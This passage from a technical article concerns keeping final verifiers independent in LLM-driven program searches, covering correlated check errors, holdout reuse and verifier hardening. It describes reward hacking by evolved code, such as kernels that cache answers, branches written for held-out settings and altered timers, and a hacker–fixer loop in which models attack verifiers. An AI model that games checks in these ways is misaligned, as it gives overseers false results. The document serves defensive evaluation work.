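| | Verifier passes | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen passes | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Screen rejects | 6 | 134 | 140 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The screen misses 60 of the 200 flawed candidates, or 30%, and the verifier misses 20, or 10%. Of the 60 that get past the screen, the verifier misses 14, or 23%. The covariance between their errors is 14/200 − (0.30 × 0.10) = 0.04, and the correlation is about 0.29.

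The top row alone shows how many flawed candidates get through the cascade, but not why. A verifier that misses 23% of all flawed candidates, independently of the screen, would produce the same top row. It would also pass about 33 of the 140 candidates that the screen rejected, whereas this verifier passes only 6. So this verifier is good at catching flaws in general but much worse at catching flaws that the screen misses.

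If the verifier is simply weak, a stricter version of it should help. But if it shares a blind spot with the screen, a stricter version may well share it too, and a different kind of check is more likely to help.

Running the verifier on rejected candidates takes extra time, but a random sample of them is enough if the counts are scaled up. If the verifier runs on 70 of the 140 rejected candidates and passes 3, an estimated 6 of all 140 would pass. At the speed of CacheCraft's larger sample, verifying 50 rejected candidates would take about five hours.

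### How many flawed candidates are enough

With 200 flawed candidates, the example leaves little doubt that the errors overlap. The verifier missed 14 of 60 in one row and 6 of 140 in the other, and if the checks were independent, chance would almost never produce such a difference between the rows. The size of the overlap is much less certain, since the exact 95% confidence interval for 14 of 60 runs from 13% to 36%.

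Narrowing that interval to about five percentage points on either side would take roughly 275 flawed candidates that passed the screen. Only 30% of flawed candidates pass, so a plain random sample would need more than 900 flawed candidates in total. Labeling a larger share of the candidates that passed than of those rejected reduces the labeling needed, provided each group is then weighted to account for its sampling rate.

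Rare blind spots are much harder to measure. If none of *n* flawed candidates passes both checks, the true share that does could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one flawed candidate in 1,000 passes both would therefore take about 3,000 labelled flawed candidates with no such passes, and few teams could label that many by hand.

A sample from the early rounds of a search may miss an exploit that appears only later. The measurement therefore has to be repeated on fresh candidates as the search goes on. Even then, a reassuring result covers only the kinds of flaw the search has produced so far.

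When a check gives varying verdicts, as an LLM judge often does, repeating it on the same flawed candidates reveals how strongly its verdicts are correlated. Two verdicts per candidate are enough. If *m*₁ is the average share of passes and *m*₂ is the share of candidates that pass both times, then

correlation = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

In one of Han's synthetic tests, the correlation estimated from two verdicts per case was 0.274, when the true value was 0.30. This method measures how much a second run of the same check would add. It doesn't measure the overlap with a different check, and it doesn't work on a check that always gives the same verdict.

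Estimating the reliability ceiling takes far more data than estimating the correlation. Han compared two artificial cases. In one, the check always passed 10% of the flawed candidates, so the ceiling was 91%. In the other, each of those candidates had a 97% chance of passing each check, so enough checks would catch them all. The two cases looked almost the same with five verdicts per candidate but clearly different with 50. For a short cascade the difference hardly matters, because a flaw with a 97% chance of passing each check still gets past five of them 86% of the time.

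### Three or more checks

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that with three or more models, the individual failure rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail at once. Measuring the overlap between each pair of stages is therefore not enough to work out the joint failure rate of a cascade with more than two stages.

A small example makes this clear. Suppose three checks each pass 100 of 200 flawed candidates, and every pair of checks has exactly 50 candidates that both pass. Each pair then looks perfectly independent. Divide the 200 candidates into four groups of 50:

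- If one group passes all three checks and each of the other groups passes a different single check, 50 candidates get through the whole cascade.
- If one group fails all three checks and each of the other groups passes a different pair of checks, no candidate gets through.
- If the checks are fully independent, about 25 get through, spread over no particular group.

The three cases have the same pairwise counts, but the number of flawed candidates that get through is 50, 0 or 25.

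Chen also measured the difference on real models. When 67 language models from 21 providers answered 330 mathematics problems, all of them were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of language models predicted 2.3%, and a simpler one based on the average correlation predicted 2.1%. In random subsets of the language models, the simpler prediction was accurate for subsets of two but fell further below the actual rate as the subsets grew, as one would expect if every language model gets the same few problems wrong.

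These were models answering questions, not checks judging candidates, and the 5.2% is based on only 17 cases, with an exact 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. A wrong answer key would make every model fail at once, so a few defective problems could explain part of the gap. But a faulty key or specification also affects every stage of a cascade in the same way, and the pairwise figures would understate the damage there too.

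When a cascade has several stages, it is safer to run every stage on the same flawed candidates and count those that pass all of them. The count applies only to the task used to measure it. For example, Chen gave models the same 79 science questions in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, there was almost no question that every model got wrong, perhaps because with dozens of models somebody usually guesses right. When the models had to write their own answers, they all got the same 10 questions wrong.

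## Keeping the final verifier independent during a search

The overlap between a screen and a final verifier can grow during a search, even if nobody changes either check. This happens when the verifier's results influence later candidates, or when it scores candidates on inputs the search has already used.

### How a separate check loses its independence

The final verifier's results can influence a search even when no software connects them. Suppose an engineer runs the verifier every evening, reads why the leading candidates failed, and adjusts the search's prompt before restarting it. The verifier's results then partly shape the next day's candidates. After enough evenings, the leading candidates will tend to pass the verifier whether or not they are sound.

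Reusing inputs does harm even without feedback. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates that answer yes-or-no questions, and each candidate's true accuracy is 50%. The screen scores all of them on the same 100 questions. A candidate's score has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The highest of 1,000 such scores is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 66%.

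If the final verifier scores the winner on the same 100 questions, it will also report 66%, however carefully it marks the answers. On 100 new questions, the winner would average 50% and would reach 60% less than 3% of the time. This protection holds only if the verifier scores a single candidate on the new questions. If it scores the top 50 candidates on them and reports the best, the reported score will average about 61%.

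A search that learns from the scores can do much worse. Suppose the 1,000 candidates guess independently, and the search learns only whether each one scored above or below 50. It then combines them into a new candidate by majority vote, reversing the answers of those that scored below 50. Each vote is right on about 54% of the 100 questions, and the majority is right on about 99%. On new questions, the combined candidate is still right half the time.

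Real searches show the same effect. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score on that set was higher than the accuracy on 600 unused questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that two of four program-search systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems in ALE, a benchmark with public and private tests.

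### Google's evaluator guidance for AlphaEvolve

Google's user documentation for AlphaEvolve describes a careful cascade in which every stage guides the search. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides the evaluation into three gates:

1. Validation checks syntax and security without running the program. A program that fails gets a huge penalty, such as −10¹², and skips the other gates.
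2. Verification runs the program in an isolated environment and counts how many correctness tests it passes.
3. Evaluation measures performance, for example speed or memory use.

The harness combines the results into one score for AlphaEvolve to maximise. It also returns the separate scores and penalties, along with text describing what went wrong, which goes into later prompts.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8 instead of being rejected. This speeds up the search but also gradually steers it towards passing those particular tests. The guide also puts out-of-sample validation, which uses a separate dataset, in the third gate. Once the validation scores go back to AlphaEvolve, that dataset no longer gives an independent result.

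The final verifier therefore has to come from outside the three gates. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users to validate winners on held-out data after the experiment. It also recommends keeping the scoring code in a file hidden from the language model, and running each evolved function twice on the same input to check that the outputs match. The repeated run catches programs that rely on random outputs to score well. It would not catch a program that stores its first answer and returns it again, as some GPU kernels did.

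### Repeatable seeds and unpredictable inputs

The same page recommends fixed random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the "random" inputs a program generates, so fixing it means all candidates are tested on the same inputs. Differences in score then come from the candidates, and a weak program can't win by being rerun until it gets easy inputs.

But a fixed seed also means that every candidate is tested on the same inputs. Over thousands of rounds, candidates can adapt to those inputs, and a program that can read the seed could compute them in advance.

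One compromise is to draw new inputs each round and run both the current best candidate and its challenger on them. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) uses this method in searches that edit prompts. With one challenger per round, it doubles the number of evaluations. It also suits AlphaEvolve poorly, because AlphaEvolve's database compares programs from many rounds, whose scores would come from different inputs. The benefit to the search itself is uncertain. In one small experiment, Hu and Tang drew a new set every round, and the final result did not improve.

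A final verifier avoids this trade-off because the team can choose a new seed after freezing the winner's code, then record it so that others can repeat the test. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a similar rule to data analysis by requiring the agent to commit to its analysis of each batch before it sees the outcomes.

New inputs help only if their differences could not have been predicted during the search. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models optimise kernels for Apple GPUs over 10 to 15 rounds, then tested each winner once in a setting not used in the search, such as a different array size. Of 53 kernels that had become at least 5% faster during the search, 16 were less than 5% faster or gave wrong answers in the new setting. One was 8.1 times as fast as the starting kernel in the search settings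 and 0.9 times as fast in the new one. Not all 16 had exploited the test, since two had no room to run faster on that hardware.

Three of the task descriptions had accidentally named the held-out setting, and some models wrote special code for it. The kernels with this code passed the final check. When Gallego removed the names and repeated the searches, the special code disappeared, and the result for one kernel fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the starting speed.

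Keeping a setting secret doesn't help if it comes from a short public list, such as the standard sizes in cryptography, because a model can write a branch for each possibility. Unusual array sizes worked better: a size of 1536 exposed one kernel that had been tuned for powers of two. The final check also has to measure speed again in the new setting, because most of the kernels tuned to the tested settings still gave correct answers there.

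### The reusable holdout

Drawing new inputs is easy when a program generates them but expensive when people have to label them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to use one labelled set many times. The search can see all of a training set but can reach the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The user chooses a threshold, a noise level and a budget. The algorithm then works as follows:

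1. The search submits a candidate, and Thresholdout calculates its average score on both sets.
2. It compares the difference between the two scores with the threshold, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, Thresholdout returns the training score. The search could have calculated that score itself, so it learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If the difference is larger, the candidate has probably overfitted the training set. Thresholdout returns the held-out score with noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
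5. When the budget reaches zero, Thresholdout stops answering.

The noise hides the effect of any single item, which keeps the search from tailoring candidates to particular items. This is the principle of differential privacy, which statisticians also use to publish totals without revealing any one person's data.

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data in which no attribute truly predicted the label. They generated 20,000 examples, each with a random label and 10,000 random attributes, and split the examples equally between the two sets. A simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them in a vote, as with the coin-flippers above. With an ordinary held-out set, the reported accuracy was over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points, the threshold they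 had chosen.

The method provably keeps every answer within a chosen error of the candidate's true average score, with a chosen probability, until the budget runs out. This holds no matter how the search chooses its candidates. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them overfit.

The theorem assumes that the items are drawn independently from the same source as the cases that matter later. It covers only the average score, so a candidate can still fail badly on rare inputs. It also assumes that the scoring is correct. If the labels are wrong or the specification leaves out a requirement, Thresholdout accurately estimates a score that doesn't measure what was intended.

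The theorem also requires impractically large samples. For 1,000 candidates, a budget of 10, an error of five points and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 70 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants for direct use, and their own experiment used much looser settings without the formal guarantee.

### What later searches adopted

No published program or prompt search seems to have used Thresholdout itself. Some recent work builds on SparseValidate, a simpler method from the same paper. SparseValidate gives only yes-or-no answers and limits how many can be yes.

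Counting the possible histories shows why this works. Suppose a search submits up to 200 candidates, one at a time, and learns only whether the verifier accepts each one. The team retires the held-out set after five acceptances. Each new candidate can depend on the held-out set only through the pattern of earlier answers. There are about 2.6 billion patterns with fewer than five acceptances, so any one search strategy could submit at most 2.6 billion different candidates across all of these patterns.

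Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then gives the number of items needed for 95% confidence that no submitted candidate scores more than five points above its true accuracy:

| What the search can learn | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the verifier tests one candidate chosen in advance | about 600 |
| Up to 200 verdicts, ending at the fifth acceptance | about 4,900 |
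| 200 verdicts with any number of acceptances | about 28,000 |

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a program search called REUSE. In each of 200 rounds, a small Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to a machine-learning program that classifies forest cover. The search got detailed feedback from a separate development set. REUSE compared each proposal with the current program on a fixed evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and the search learned only which proposal, if any, was accepted. Under other acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. Every change accepted under REUSE was a real improvement, and the final programs scored within 0.04 percentage points of those produced by the best rival rule.

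The drawback of REUSE is that it requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. For example, with 10,000 items, eight proposals per round, a 5% error level, and a proposal that changes the outcome on 10% of items, the published formula puts the smallest reliably detectable improvement at about 1.2 points in the first round. By round 100, after five acceptances, it is about 3.1 points, so a search that advances by many small steps would stall.

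Hamm and Zhang extend the bound to each category of task separately, so that a gain in one category can't hide a loss in another. Their proof covers a reused set, but in their experiments with prompts they drew new items for each decision.

### Hardening a verifier by attacking it

These guarantees concern luck and overfitting, and they assume that the verifier scores each item correctly. An exploit breaks that assumption, so the verifier itself needs repair. The hacker–fixer loop of Zhong and colleagues automates the repair with three roles, each played by a language model or, for the last, sometimes by a known solution:

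1. The hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts per round and may read the verifier's code.
2. If the hacker succeeds, the fixer edits the verifier to block that exploit.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If the new verifier rejects the solver's work, the system undoes the edit.

The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the rounds run out. Tasks that use the same test software also share their repairs.

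Gemini 3 Flash was both the hacker and the fixer. Zhong and colleagues tested the result with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and, on KernelBench, with Claude Opus 4.7, which comes from another company. Some attacks followed published strategies, and in others the model had to find its own. The KernelBench figures come from one matrix multiplication task because all tasks in that level share a verifier.

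| Attacks | Success before hardening | Success after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published strategies, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, own strategies, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, published strategies, Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 0% |
| KernelBench, own strategies, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, published strategies, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, own strategies, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |

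Terminal Bench consists of varied command-line tasks, so a repair for one often doesn't fit another. Some tasks can't be checked from inside the test environment, because a proper solution and a shortcut leave identical traces.

The zeros for KernelBench may overstate how well the hardened verifier would resist attacks during a search. Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and then ran the same kernels against each version of the verifier, so the attackers never adapted to the hardened one, as a search would. The loop's own hacker, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the run stopped after about 24 hours. Each model made 49 attacks using its own strategies, so zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

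Hardening can also make a verifier reject honest work. On KernelBench, the team used a known solution in place of the solver. That solution did not use the standard method for loading custom kernels, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking that method. The final verifier then rejected every honest solution from the two stronger models. After the team had the fixer relax two defences, the verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's, and still blocked all the attacks. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65% after hardening.

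### Does a hardened verifier inherit blind spots?

A hacker-fixer loop can fix only the exploits that the hacker finds. If the hacker and fixer come from the same model family, exploits that this family tends to miss might remain in the verifier.

Some evidence that this happens comes from a simpler version of the KernelBench experiment, in which the hacker could not read the verifier's code and tasks did not share repairs. After two rounds the hacker found nothing more, so the loop classified the task as robust. The repairs had cut the success rate of strategies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the Gemini hacker, from 76% to 20%, but the rate for Claude's strategies stayed at 61%.

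Letting the hacker read the code removed this difference, and the success rate of both models' own strategies fell to zero. The hacker could then look for weaknesses in the verifier instead of relying on the tricks it would try first. The resulting defences also block whole routes of attack, for example by running the reference and the candidate in separate processes and choosing unpredictable seeds. These measures work the same way whoever writes the candidate. This result comes from one run on one task, and Terminal Bench had no test with another company's model.

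Zhong and colleagues argue that shared habits can even be useful, because a hacker from the same generation as the model under test is likely to find the exploits that model would find. This is reasonable for one attempt at a task, but less reassuring for a search that makes tens of thousands of attempts and builds on every partial success.

The loop is also unlikely to find a misreading of the task that the hacker, fixer and solver share, because the hacker looks for ways to pass without solving the task as it interprets it. If all three interpret the task as requiring a €5 shipping fee for a 20 kg parcel that should ship free, none of them will identify the wrong fee as an exploit.

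### Measures in order of cost

The following order starts with measures that take little work per candidate and leaves the most expensive for the few winners.

| Measure | Main cost | What it can catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the candidate, reference and scoring code separately | One-off engineering, then a short start-up delay for each run | Altered timers, leftover answers in memory | Tuning to known inputs |
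| Draw new inputs after the search ends | Little if a program generates them, more if people must label them | Lucky winners, tuning to the search's inputs | Errors in the labels or in the program that generates the inputs |
| Write tests from the specification alone | A few model calls, and someone to settle disagreements | Mistakes copied from the candidate's code | Misreadings that the specification invites |
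| Add a different kind of check | Expert time to design it, and often minutes or hours per winner | Blind spots of the first method | Omissions in a shared specification |
| Have a person audit the winners | Probably hours of expert time per winner | Results that satisfy the specification but not its purpose | Whatever the auditor also overlooks |

Separating the candidate from the scoring code comes first, because a candidate that can alter that code can defeat every later test on the same machine. In GPU tests, changing the order in which the reference and the candidate run blocks one way of doing this, but running the candidate in a separate process blocks many more.

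Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the final one on 64 questions never used in the search. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the search's nominal budget of 1,280, and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Measuring a gain of only a few points would take several hundred questions. If the winning instruction fails on the new questions and the team changes the search in response, the team needs another set of unused questions.

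Tests written from the specification in a fresh conversation take little compute, so a team can also prepare them before the search starts and keep them hidden until the end.

A different kind of check, like the brute-force count for the graph gadgets, may be too slow to use on every candidate but can still be practical for a few winners. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) searched for formulas that approximate differential equations on a grid. Language models proposed only the structure of each formula, and ordinary software calculated and tested the coefficients. After 1,200 evaluations across all the search methods, they took the best proposal from each of four language-model searches and rebuilt its coefficients as exact fractions. They then checked the required identities without rounding, and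 all four proposals passed.

In that search, the numerical tests accepted 55% of proposals when the models saw full measurements of earlier attempts, and 17% when they saw no record of those attempts. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that withholding all results would slow a search considerably. It is better to give the search detailed feedback from the screen and withhold only the final check's results.

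Someone has to decide in advance which result counts when an LLM judge and a different kind of check disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends that a rejection by a mechanical rule always override a judge's approval.

Winners that seem too good deserve the closest scrutiny, as the CacheCraft team recognized. Gallego found that a text search for branches that check for particular settings flagged every kernel that had used such branches to exploit the test. The search could not flag a kernel that ran at a third of its original speed in the new setting, because that kernel had no new branch. An audit therefore works better when the auditor can run the candidate on new cases as well as read its code.

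### When accuracy is the better buy

Keeping the verifier independent takes time and money that a team might do better to spend on a more accurate verifier. In the first worked example, the screen missed 30% of flawed candidates and the verifier 10%, so 3% would pass both if their errors were independent.

A verifier that misses only 3% of flawed candidates does at least as well as an independent version of the present one, however correlated it is with the screen, because at most 3% of flawed candidates can get past it. In general, if the screen misses a share *a* and the present verifier misses a share *b*, a new verifier that misses *ab* or less is at least as good as making the present one independent. With this screen, the new verifier has to miss 3.3 times fewer flawed candidates than the present one. With a stricter screen that misses only 5%, it has to miss 20 times fewer, and making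 the present verifier independent is probably easier.

Errors that come from small samples are easy to reduce by adding more items. In one experiment by Hamm and Zhang, quadrupling the validation sample helped much more than hiding the items from the model editing the prompts. With 10 items per category, the prompt search overstated its gain by 6.8 points if the model could see the items and by 4.6 points if it couldn't. With 40 items per category, the overstatement was about one point either way.

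A larger sample can also improve the search itself. When Hu and Tang increased the question set from 16 to 256, the smallest model's real gain on a question-sorting task rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. But this took 16 times as many evaluations, and the larger set brought no clear gain on school mathematics problems. If the aim is only to report the winner's score honestly, using 64 unused questions takes far fewer evaluations.

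The calculation with *a* and *b* also assumes a fixed batch of candidates, but a long search can still exploit any remaining blind spot that the scorer and verifier share. Independence is unnecessary only when the verifier's miss rate is zero, as with an exact check of a finite object.

More of the same testing doesn't help when the error is systematic, as it was in CacheCraft. A team can test for systematic error by running some flawed candidates that passed the verifier through a much larger version of the same check. If the larger version catches them, more testing of that kind is worthwhile; otherwise, the team should invest in a different kind of check.
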